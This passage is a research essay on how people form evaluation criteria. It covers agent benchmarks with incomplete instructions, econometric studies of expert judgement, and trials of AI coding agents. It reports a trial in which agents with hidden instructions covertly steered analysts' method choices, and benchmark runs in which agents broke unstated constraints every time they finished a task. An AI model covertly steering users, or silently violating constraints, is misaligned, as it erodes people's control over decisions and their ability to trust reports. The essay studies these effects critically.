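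Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. Another had a rule against hashtags, and realised only after grading several tweets that it should also exclude "Nike" when it came from "#Nike".

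In the hashtag case, the person seems to have noticed a gap in a rule and may have held the same view all along. The people who relaxed the proper-noun rule did change their standard, either because they decided a stray word does little harm or because they had got used to the model's mistakes. They were also grading a task the researchers had chosen, so they may never have thought about what a good answer would look like. A lawyer who has reviewed contracts for twenty years probably has less left to discover about their own criteria.

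*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria that experts and lay users set before and after seeing outputs. Some concerns became less prominent afterwards, perhaps because the examples narrowed people's attention. Language models also tended to build criteria around the outputs they were shown. So a criterion that appears during grading may reflect the examples more than the grader's aims. Designers of newer tools have mostly assumed that criteria will drift. The tool in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for instance, derives its scoring rules from outputs instead of asking users to state them first.

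In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish wishes that people haven't mentioned from wishes they haven't formed. Their example is someone who asks for an essay with a "unique" tone but couldn't say what kind if asked. This person rejects one draft as too emotional and the next as too distant, and only then realises that they want something personal but restrained.

Kim and colleagues trained a model to offer options in such cases, then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with that model or one of two others. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained version, a difference of one person if the groups were equal in size. Only four of the 75 conversations contained a genuine reversal of preference, which is the more useful result here. People seem mostly to have added detail to their first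 request, which was incomplete but still true. However, the sessions averaged about 15 minutes, and people may well reverse themselves more often over a project that lasts months.

### Rating the same idea twice

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether researchers' judgements changed over weeks. They asked 63 researchers in six departments at Duke University to rate a set of seven research ideas, and a second set of seven a median of 23 days later. Six ideas in each set came from an AI system. The seventh, the control, came from a published paper close to the researcher's field and was the same both times, but participants didn't know that an idea would be repeated. They scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight dimensions, including originality, feasibility and clarity, which produced 7,938 ratings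 in total.

The first version of the paper excluded people whose two scores for the control idea were extremely far apart. It reported that the remaining 57 rated the idea 0.61 points higher the second time, the upward drift that gave the paper its title. A revision in March 2026 includes all 63 people, and the rise falls to 0.44 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01, P = 0.121), which could easily be chance. The rise is statistically significant under only one of the seven rules for excluding outliers tested in the revision. If the true average rise is 0.44, a study would need about 200 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

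The evidence that individuals are inconsistent is much stronger. Zhang and colleagues measured test-retest reliability on a scale where 1 means that everyone repeats their score exactly and 0 means that the second score bears no relation to the first. Overall quality scored 0.59. They calculated that one person's score has to change by about 4.4 points before it is safe to rule out noise. If a researcher gives an idea 5 in March and 8 in April, the change may reflect something they learned or just a better mood.

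The relative weights that researchers put on originality, feasibility, clarity and the other dimensions did not change significantly. This part of the study comes closest to judgement in the narrow sense, because it concerns how much each quality matters. It suggests that a department could tell a machine how to trade originality against feasibility, even if its members would score a particular idea differently next month. But the analysis fitted one set of weights to the whole group, and those weights would hardly change if some researchers came to care more about originality and others less.

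Zhang and colleagues also used the first-round ratings to tune the AI system's evaluator, which then chose the ideas for the second round. Researchers rated the new selection 0.29 points higher than the old one. But their ratings of the control idea, which nobody had improved, rose by 0.44, so the AI ideas fell about 0.15 points relative to the control (P = 0.611).

The paper concludes that tuning to one round of ratings produced only transient gains, but these numbers are not enough to establish that. The experiment found no lasting benefit, but the 95% confidence interval for the corrected change runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.5, so it could have missed a real gain of 0.29. The tuned evaluator also chose from the same pool of 100 ideas as before, and on average the person had already rated 2.8 of its six choices.

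### Telling inconsistency from learning

Two ratings of the same idea can differ for two reasons:

change in score = change in view + change in noise

One idea and two ratings are not enough to separate the two terms for a given person. The 4.4-point threshold is calculated as if all the variation within individuals were noise, so it is too high if some of that variation was real learning.

A third rating would help distinguish a change of mind from noise. Someone who scores an idea 5, then 8, then 8 again has probably changed their mind, while 5, 8, 5 looks more like noise. Researchers could also ask for two ratings a few days apart, before people have had much time to learn, and compare how much they differ with how much ratings differ over several months. The gaps in the Duke study ranged from days to weeks, and longer gaps didn't predict higher scores. But if people learned different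 things, some scores could have risen while others fell, and that analysis could have missed the changes because they cancelled out.

More control ideas would reduce the noise. If each person had four instead of one, and the errors were independent, the threshold for a person's average score would fall from 4.4 points to 2.2. Zhang and colleagues recommend more controls and more rounds, although their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

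None of this shows whether seeing results caused the change. Everyone at Duke saw AI-generated ideas, so the effect of seeing them can't be separated from the effects of time passing and growing familiarity with the form. Researchers could separate these causes by randomly assigning only one group to see AI ideas between the two ratings of the control, or by randomly varying the order of the ideas, as in the test suggested earlier for the economic adviser's preferences.

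Researchers could test whether revised criteria do more than describe the examples people have already seen. Participants would write criteria, grade one batch of outputs, revise the criteria and then grade a fresh batch. If the revised criteria predict the fresh grades better than the original criteria do, people have learned something general about what they want.

People can also say which of their two verdicts they stand by. Some of Shankar's participants changed their earlier grades, which is better evidence of learning than a shift in an average score. But grades can also stay consistent after someone changes their mind. One participant twice marked an output as bad, without thinking it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

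### Instructions with something missing

Experiments on AI agents usually start with complete instructions and remove part of them. They measure what happens when someone knows the criteria but hasn't given the agent all of them. These studies can't show whether people know what they want, because the criteria exist from the start.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *AM-Bench* with 48 computer tasks, such as setting the permissions on a directory. They tested five models with four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and context) in a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it finished the intended task and obeyed every intended constraint, including any the instructions left out.

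| Problem with the instructions | Finished the task | Finished and obeyed the constraints |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 0.0% |

When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished the job as often as they did with full instructions, but they broke a rule every time they finished. The violations were this frequent partly because the researchers supplied tools that broke the unstated rules. Still, a manager who checked only whether the job was finished would have noticed nothing wrong.

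Models sometimes meet requirements that people leave out of their prompts. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 plausible requirements for tasks such as giving travel advice. Models met an unstated requirement almost perfectly in 41.1% of cases. The figure was 70.7% for formatting requirements, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in special circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. When developers updated a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

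Stating every requirement also had a drawback, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list grew. Yang and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. With the models they tested, even a person who knew all their criteria in advance couldn't hand over the full list without losing some accuracy.

### Agents that ask

An agent can learn criteria that a person has but didn't think to mention by asking questions. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that interacting with a user improved performance on under-specified programming tasks by up to 74%, but that models struggled to tell which instructions were incomplete. In AM-Bench, agents asked questions in about 9% to 11% of under-specified runs with three of the four harnesses, and in 27% with the other.

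Nobody answered those questions, so Huang and colleagues used the same agent's results with full instructions to estimate how much answers would have helped. When the goal was missing, the success rate would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. An agent has little reason to ask about a constraint it doesn't suspect, and when the constraints were missing, the rate would have risen only from 0% to 3.2%.

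Some gaps are hard to spot until the work begins. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five such gaps. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor-racing data without defining "quick". With full information, four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved only 5% to 39% when they had to judge for themselves when to ask a simulated colleague. On the programming tasks, their success rates fell from 67–85% to 1–9%.

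On the database tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing details when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written instructions. The missing details did not change during the tasks, so new questions halfway through a project are weak evidence that the work is changing anyone's aims.

Agents can learn to ask better questions. After Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model to ask relevant questions, it solved more tasks, including kinds it hadn't trained on. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether it needed to ask 84% of the time. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions, while the burden on the user grows.

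The timing of an answer also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks from *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing chosen pieces of information from long assignments. Agents received the missing piece at different points in their work. In one set of tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded in at least one of three attempts 40% of the time. This rose to 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 50% when they learned it three tenths of the way through. By seven tenths, learning it no longer helped. Learning which data to use still helped slightly at the halfway point.

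These results come from a small number of tasks and from models released in late 2025. When the models could choose whether and when to ask a question, two first asked 43% and 50% of the way through a task on average, and a third never asked. Asking that late didn't help much when the missing information was the goal.

The timing finding is a problem if people discover their criteria by looking at results. An agent benefits most from hearing the goal near the start, when it has produced little for anyone to look at. Starting again with the corrected goal would solve this, but someone would have to pay for the work twice.

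## Telling judgement from skill in records of expert decisions

Grading exercises show what people want when a researcher asks them, while hospital and court records contain millions of decisions that experts made when someone's health or liberty depended on the result. If an observer could infer from those decisions how much the experts valued each possible outcome, nobody would need to ask them.

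Different causes can produce the same decisions. Suppose one doctor gives antibiotics to 12 of every 100 patients with a bad cough and a colleague gives them to 9. The first doctor may worry more about leaving pneumonia untreated, which is a difference in judgement, or may be worse at reading X-rays and treat three more patients to be safe, which is a difference in prediction. Economists call this an identification problem. The payoff model has separate terms for the forecast and the payoffs, but a medical record contains only the action that resulted from both.

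### Radiologists and pneumonia

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) splits a diagnosis into two steps, evaluation and selection. The radiologist first ranks patients by how likely they are to have pneumonia, then chooses a cut-off and diagnoses everyone above it. Skill is the accuracy of the ranking. Preferences are the weights the radiologist puts on missing a case and on treating a healthy person, so they correspond to judgement in the narrow sense.

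The study covers 4.66 million chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015, read by 3,199 radiologists. Chan and colleagues counted a case as missed if the patient went home without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days. They couldn't count false diagnoses of pneumonia, because once a patient has taken antibiotics it is often impossible to tell whether they ever had it.

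Comparing radiologists is fair only if they see similar patients. Hospitals usually give an X-ray to whoever is on call, so among patients who arrive at the same place at similar times, chance largely decides who reads the image. Economists call this quasi-random assignment because it works much like a lottery without being designed as one. Chan and colleagues tested it using 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted whether a patient got a diagnosis, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist had a high diagnosis rate. A small imbalance remained, so they also ran the analysis on the 44 of 104 hospital groups where patients' ages showed no sign of imbalance.

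Now suppose that all radiologists are equally skilled and differ only in their cut-offs. A radiologist who diagnoses 12% of patients then flags everyone that a 9% colleague would flag, plus another 3%. Each extra patient either has pneumonia, which means one missed case fewer, or doesn't, which leaves the number of missed cases unchanged. So if only preferences differ,

−1 ≤ (difference in miss rate) / (difference in diagnosis rate) ≤ 0

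In the data this ratio is +0.29, meaning that radiologists who diagnose more cases also miss about 29 more for every 100 extra diagnoses. The ratio is slightly higher (0.34) in the 44 better-balanced hospital groups. Some patients with missed pneumonia presumably went to other hospitals, but the main findings also held among veterans who relied heavily on the Veterans Health Administration.

Differences in preferences alone can't produce this pattern. If skill were assumed to be equal, the same data would imply that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes people more likely to come back with it.

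### Why a weaker reader diagnoses more

Chan and colleagues then fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition. The signal's correlation with the true condition averages 0.85, and runs from 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill to 0.93 for one at the 90th. On average, radiologists treat a missed case as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone with that weight should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability is above

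1 / (1 + 6.71) ≈ 13%

This is the same calculation that sets the board's threshold for running its campaign. A radiologist who reads X-rays well can put most patients' chance of pneumonia far below or far above the 13% threshold. One who reads them badly is unsure about many more patients, and a patient with a 20% chance of pneumonia should get antibiotics because 20% is above the threshold. The weaker reader therefore diagnoses more people, but still misses more cases because some patients with pneumonia look healthy to that reader.

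Putting the paper's estimates into its formula for the best cut-off shows how the two explanations differ. About 5% of patients in this calculation have pneumonia.

| Radiologist | Weight on a missed case | Patients diagnosed | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average skill, worries less | 5.60 | 9.9% | 1.2% |
| Average skill, worries more | 7.91 | 12.1% | 0.9% |
| High skill (0.93), average worry | 6.71 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
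| Low skill (0.76), average worry | 6.71 | 11.8% | 1.5% |

The radiologist who worries more and the one with low skill diagnose almost the same share of patients, and only their missed cases distinguish them. In *Missed diagnoses*, an account of the study from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Gentzkow says that some doctors diagnose many patients "because they just aren't sure".

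In the model, giving every radiologist the same skill removes 39% of the variation in diagnosis rates and 78% of the variation in miss rates. Giving them all the same preferences removes 29% of the variation in diagnosis rates and has no significant effect on the variation in miss rates. These percentages depend on the assumption that the noise in the signals follows a bell curve, but the finding that radiologists differ in skill does not, because it comes directly from the positive ratio.

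In this model, giving all doctors a single cut-off to make them more consistent does slightly more harm than good, because it reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, which do more harm. Improving skill helps much more. If two radiologists pooled their readings and their errors were independent, they would close 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis.

A hospital can supply the judgement and leave the reading of X-rays to someone else if it sets the cut-off for diagnosis as a probability, such as 13%, and whoever reads the X-rays knows how reliable their own readings are. The same probability cut-off is right for every reader with the same payoffs, whether a person or a machine. A cut-off based on the signal, such as "diagnose when the lung looks at least this cloudy", fails because the same cloudiness is weaker evidence when a poor reader sees it.

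People often don't know how skilled they are, which makes the estimates of preferences less secure. A radiologist who overrates their own skill will usually diagnose too few patients, and will look in the data like someone who cares less about missed cases. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken beliefs about skill, or outside incentives, could explain what they call preferences. The gap between 5.60 and 7.91 may therefore overstate how much radiologists disagree about the importance of missed cases.

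### Choosing an operation and performing it

An obstetrician who decides on a caesarean section also has to perform it, whereas a radiologist's work on an X-ray ends with a report. In *Diagnosing Expertise*, Currie and MacLeod (2013) tried to separate the obstetrician's decision from the surgery, using records of all births in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006.

They first estimated how doctors across the state responded to each recorded feature of a pregnancy, which gave every patient a score h for how suitable she was for a caesarean. Then they estimated, for each doctor, how closely the decision to operate followed that score:

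chance that doctor j operates on patient i = F(θⱼ × hᵢ + γⱼ)

F converts the total into a probability. A doctor with a high θ operates much more often on high-risk patients than on low-risk ones, and Currie and MacLeod use θ to measure decision-making. The other term, γ, is the doctor's general readiness to operate. It rises with surgical skill, because an operation is safer when the surgeon is skilled, but it also rises with the fee, so Currie and MacLeod measured surgical skill separately.

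The table gives the estimated effect of improving each ability by one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average doctor and one better than five-sixths of colleagues.

| Improvement in | Caesareans, low-risk half | Caesareans, high-risk half | Bad outcomes, low-risk half | Bad outcomes, high-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | −15.5% | +5.5% | −15.3% | −9.1% |
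| Surgical skill | +16.5% | +8.7% | −55.3% | −50.4% |

Doctors with better surgical skill perform more caesareans on all women, while doctors with better judgement perform fewer on women who don't need them and more on women who do. Most caesareans are in the high-risk half, so better decisions would have meant 7,490 fewer among low-risk women over the ten years and 14,975 more among high-risk women. Telling doctors to do fewer caesareans overall could therefore harm the patients who need them most.

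Surgical skill affects health far more than decision-making does, but Currie and MacLeod think it may be easier to improve decisions, for example with checklists or computer-aided diagnosis, than to make bad surgeons good. This gives some support to dividing the work, since a hospital could improve one ability without changing the other.

What Currie and MacLeod call decision-making is mostly prediction. Doctors score well if they sort patients by risk, and the measure assumes that the goal is a healthy mother and baby. It also compares each doctor with the average New Jersey obstetrician, so a doctor who departs from average practice for a good reason scores lower. Currie and MacLeod checked whether this matters and found that patients had worse outcomes when their doctors followed the recorded risks less closely. They take no position on why those doctors decide badly.

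A doctor may score low on decision-making because of a difference in aims. Another version of the paper, Currie and MacLeod (2014), allows for doctors who respond to the mother's own preferences, which the birth records don't contain. A doctor who gave those preferences a lot of weight would follow the recorded risks less closely and so get a lower score. Health outcomes wouldn't show that this doctor had decided well, even if every patient got the birth she wanted. The effect is probably small for caesareans, because earlier studies found little evidence that patients' preferences explain the large differences between providers. It could be much larger for architects or financial advisers, whose clients want very different things.

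### Payoffs that an algorithm leaves out

Judges who decide whether to jail a defendant before trial have to predict what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make that prediction and simulated letting it decide instead. In the simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or the number jailed fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

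These figures may make judges look worse at predicting risk than they are, because the judges might have had aims other than preventing crime. Suppose a judge releases the riskier of two defendants because that person, if jailed, would lose a job and leave two children without a parent. The decision would count as an error in a comparison with an algorithm scored only on crime, even if the judge predicted the risk perfectly. The algorithm's results look better partly because the comparison leaves out some of what the judge cared about, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues call omitted payoffs.

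The problem is smaller for the decision they chose to study. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, points out that the law required the judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Decisions about releasing people after conviction often involve other considerations, so a similar comparison there would be harder to interpret.

Kleinberg and colleagues also tested some other outcomes judges might care about. The algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities in who goes to jail. A judge who cared about any of these outcomes would have had reason to prefer the algorithm's choices. But researchers can test only outcomes they have thought of and can measure, and court files don't record, for example, what happens to a defendant's children.

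The data are also incomplete, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Courts assign cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges are more lenient than others, so researchers can look at how similar defendants behaved when a lenient judge released them. Chan and colleagues note that lenient judges' extra releases led to about as much crime as if they had picked the extra defendants at random, so these judges are not simply releasing the next least risky defendants on a ranking that all judges share.

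### Conditions for calling a decision a mistake

Any pattern of releases might make sense for a judge with unusual enough values. Rambachan (2021), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, formalizes this problem and works out what an observer must assume to overcome it.

One condition is that some recorded facts about a defendant affect only the judge's predictions. A history of missed court dates, for instance, should matter only as a sign of what the defendant will do next, while age may also matter because the judge is more reluctant to jail the young than the old. Economists call this condition an exclusion restriction. Without it, a judge who releases people with poor attendance records may do so because he or she dislikes jailing them, rather than because of a mistaken prediction.

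The observer also needs some limit on how many jailed defendants would have missed court. Otherwise the judge might have noticed something in the courtroom that picked out exactly the right people to jail. Random assignment can supply the limit. Suppose that a strict judge releases 50 of every 100 defendants with clean attendance records, and 5 of the 50 fail to appear. A lenient judge with similar defendants releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. Even if the other 10 would all have failed too, that makes at most 28 failures per 100 defendants. The strict judge's jailed defendants can therefore account for at most 28 − 5 = 23 failures, and their failure rate can be no higher than

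23 / 50 = 46%

Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants of the same age and race who have repeatedly missed court, and 55% of them fail to appear. The judge has ranked the two groups wrongly. Jailing some of the second group and releasing the same number from the first would have meant fewer missed court dates. Neither an opinion about age or race nor anything the judge noticed in court can justify the choice.

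Rambachan looked for such misrankings one judge at a time, which allows judges to differ in their values and private information. Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with all judges together, which assumes that the judges share the same values and private information. By Rambachan's test, at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013, mainly by responding too little to the difference between very safe and very risky defendants. The true share may be higher, since a judge can predict badly without producing a detectable misranking.

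The test also helps to show where an algorithm should replace judges. The published version, Rambachan (2024), reports that replacing judges where the judges make systematic mistakes is better than leaving things as they are. The earlier version found that replacing them in every case could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight society gives to missed court dates compared with time in jail. That weight has to be chosen before full automation can be judged an improvement or not.

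The exclusion restriction is a claim about what a judge cares about. Rambachan suggests that researchers can take it from earlier studies, base it on legal or social norms about what ought to count, or try several versions and see how the results change. If they base it on a law that says a defendant's attendance record should matter only as a sign of risk, and a judge fails the test, they can't tell from the data whether the judge predicted badly or pursued an aim the law doesn't allow.

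### Work that doesn't reveal the right answer

Chan and colleagues list three conditions for using their method. Cases must reach the experts more or less at random, the experts must be trying to match their decisions to some fact, and that fact must become known after at least one of the possible decisions. Emergency X-rays meet all three. Much office work does not meet the first, because a good manager gives the hardest cases to the best people, and so a better lawyer may lose more often than a colleague.

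The subscription company would have trouble with the other two. If the directors skip the campaign, they will eventually find out how many of the paused customers come back. But they can't learn from any later event whether a paused customer should have counted as lost, and the method depends on such questions already having an answer.

Even where the method works, it recovers the weights that experts act on, which may differ from the ones they should use. In their main results on whether a policy would improve welfare, Chan and colleagues use the radiologists' average weight of 6.71 as society's. If every radiologist cared too little about needless antibiotics, comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal it.

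The researchers also decide in advance which consequences count. The pneumonia study includes only two kinds of error, a missed case and a false alarm. Dewey and Schön were interested in people who notice a new consequence during the work and start to care about it. A radiologist who began to worry that antibiotics breed resistant bacteria would appear in these data only as someone who minded missed cases a little less.

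## Who makes the judgement calls when an AI agent does the work

The doctors and judges in those records made their own decisions, but an analyst who works with an AI agent makes some decisions alone, accepts others from the agent and may never notice the rest. Anyone studying the analyst's judgement therefore first has to find out which decisions were the analyst's own. An Anthropic study of ordinary coding sessions found that people make most of the decisions about what to do, but in a randomised trial, also by Anthropic, professional analysts mostly chose whichever option their agent happened to favour.

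### Planning and execution in coding sessions

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a person's instructions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person writes about four prompts, and the agent responds to each with around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

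Anthropic used a language-model classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and sort them into planning and execution. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write, which language to use and which commands to run. The classifier then attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

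Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. But the classifier's definition of planning covers more than judgement. It includes deciding what counts as done, which is judgement in the narrow sense, and choosing an approach, which is often a question of how to reach a settled aim. The percentages also give every decision the same weight. If a person makes seven of the ten planning decisions in a session, the score is 70%, even if the agent's three include a consequential one, such as whether paused customers count as lost.

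The classifier also rated each person's expertise at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which accounting rules a script must enforce. Each prompt from a novice led Claude to take about five actions, compared with about twelve for an expert's prompt.

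Experts also succeeded more often. A session was a "verified success" if the classifier judged that the person had done what they set out to do and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or the person's confirmation. Novices achieved this in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%, after adjustments for the kind and value of the work. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Profession mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%.

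Anthropic did not observe what happened after a session ended, such as whether anyone used the code. The ratings of expertise and success came from the same transcripts, so someone who gave clear directions and said "yes, that works" may have scored higher on both. A session also counted as a success if people got what they set out to get, whether or not that was the right goal.

### A coin flip behind each choice

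People who hand work to an agent usually assume that they "still make the decisions that matter", as Anthropic puts it in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial that tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each used Claude Code to analyse data for a farming cooperative and then recommended a policy.

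The fictional cooperative subsidised an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined, and its board wanted to know whether to offer the service to everyone or discontinue it. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *现实版“思想钢印”*, the board would offer the service to everyone if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't defined productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices about method, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and 新智元 gives the share of analysts who chose the one their agent favoured.

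| Choice | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| Comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those that had enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without distorting the data, and to drop the option if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the instructions. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, reports that none guessed the agent had them.

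Any of these choices could decide the board's policy. If the service raises crop yield per hectare by 5% but also raises operating costs by 3%, yield per dollar of cost rises by only 1.05 / 1.03 − 1, or about 1.9%. The service would pass the board's test on yield per hectare but fail it on yield per dollar. It would also fail if enrolled farms gain 5% but the other 60% of members would gain only 1%, because the average gain across the membership would be 2.6%.

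The choice of comparison is mainly technical, since it concerns which method gives the more accurate estimate. The other three choices depend at least partly on what the cooperative cares about. For example, someone has to decide whether a gain on a small farm matters as much as the same percentage gain on a large one. The analysts followed their agents on these three about as often as on the technical choice, or more often, so they don't seem to have taken more care over questions of value.

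### How 86% becomes 72 points

Across the four choices, the analysts went with the agent's preference 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would still match its preference half the time by chance, so the baseline is 50%.

Herdagdelen and colleagues measure the effect as the difference between how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. Since each option had an even chance of being the favoured one,

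share who followed = ½ + ½ × effect

so the effect is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points. To see why, imagine 100 choices of which the agent's preference settles 72. The other 28 go the way the analyst would have gone anyway, and half of those, 14, match the coin by luck. Adding 72 and 14 gives 86.

The trial had only 50 people, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 60 to 83 points, which rules out a small effect. The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan to guard against choosing whichever method gave the most striking result. According to KIberblick, they registered it only after the first 17 participants had begun. That weakens the safeguard, but the choice of statistical method could hardly have produced an effect this large.

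Analysts often gave up a view they already held when the agent disagreed. In 38 cases, the analyst had taken a side before the agent argued for one. Analysts switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, a difference Herdagdelen and colleagues put at 53 percentage points. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different approach on two of the main choices, and the analyst told it to go with its own recommendation.

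More often the analyst had no view to give up. The agent stated its preference first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about the alternatives. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, which probably made them easier to persuade. The board was also fictional, so the analysts had only its brief to work from, whereas an analyst in a real firm could ask the directors what they meant by productivity.

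The agents in the trial were assigned preferences, so the results don't show how strongly an ordinary agent would influence the same people. But an ordinary agent isn't neutral either, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers didn't assign it a preference. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus. The trial's agents pushed different analysts in different directions because coin flips set their preferences. If everyone in a firm used the same model, its preferences would push them all the same way, and their agreement might look like independent confirmation.

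### The recommendation

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. A fifth coin flip decided whether it favoured offering the service to everyone or discontinuing it. Analysts could recommend either of these or a one-year trial. When the agent favoured offering the service to everyone, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. The estimated effect was 17 points (p = 0.069), which means a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the agent's preference made no difference. The study therefore can't rule out that it made none. Analysts may also have been more willing to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate when the agent favoured it, but the evidence for this is weaker (23 points, p = 0.110).

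The earlier choices had settled most of the decision the board would read, although people seem to have kept control of it. By the time the analysts made that decision, they already had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with. The agent's preferences on the four choices of method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This exploratory analysis wasn't part of the registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the 72-point effect.

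Likewise, even if the subscription company's directors ignored an agent's advice about the campaign, how the agent had counted paused customers could still determine their decision.

### Reasons borrowed from the agent

After the task, the analysts explained in writing why they had chosen each option over the other, without access to the conversation. In their answers, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They still remembered most of their decisions accurately.

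Analysts who repeated a good argument from the agent were not necessarily fooled. People often persuade one another at work, and someone asked why crop yield per hectare is the better measure may see no need to say who suggested it. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. But if the coins had landed the other way, most of the analysts would have chosen the other options, and many would probably have defended them with the agent's arguments for those. The coin flips therefore explain the analysts' choices much better than their stated reasons do, although those reasons show why each choice was defensible.

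According to 新智元, analysts who followed the agent on all four choices of method rated themselves about as confident in the recommendation as those who chose differently at least once. The average ratings were 71 and 73 out of 100, respectively.

Experienced people can be just as unaware of what has influenced them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment that gave estate agents and students property listings with altered asking prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations about equally. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement. IT之家 reports that in Anthropic's trial, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably changed how much the AI agent influenced people. But the trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have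 missed a moderate benefit from experience.

Expertise seems to help when an answer can be wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same AI agent on a large US company's data-science test for job applicants. Those who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and completed less as a result. Knowing what a valid analysis looks like helps an expert catch an invalid one, but it is little help in choosing between two valid analyses that answer different questions.

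### Serious errors with and without AI

The agents' influence seems to have come with a large improvement in quality. Another 11 professionals from the same pool did the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent, according to 新智元. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

If the two groups were equally prone to serious errors, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials. But these 11 people had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort, and the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the agent. It does suggest that banning agents to protect people's judgement could lead to more serious errors.

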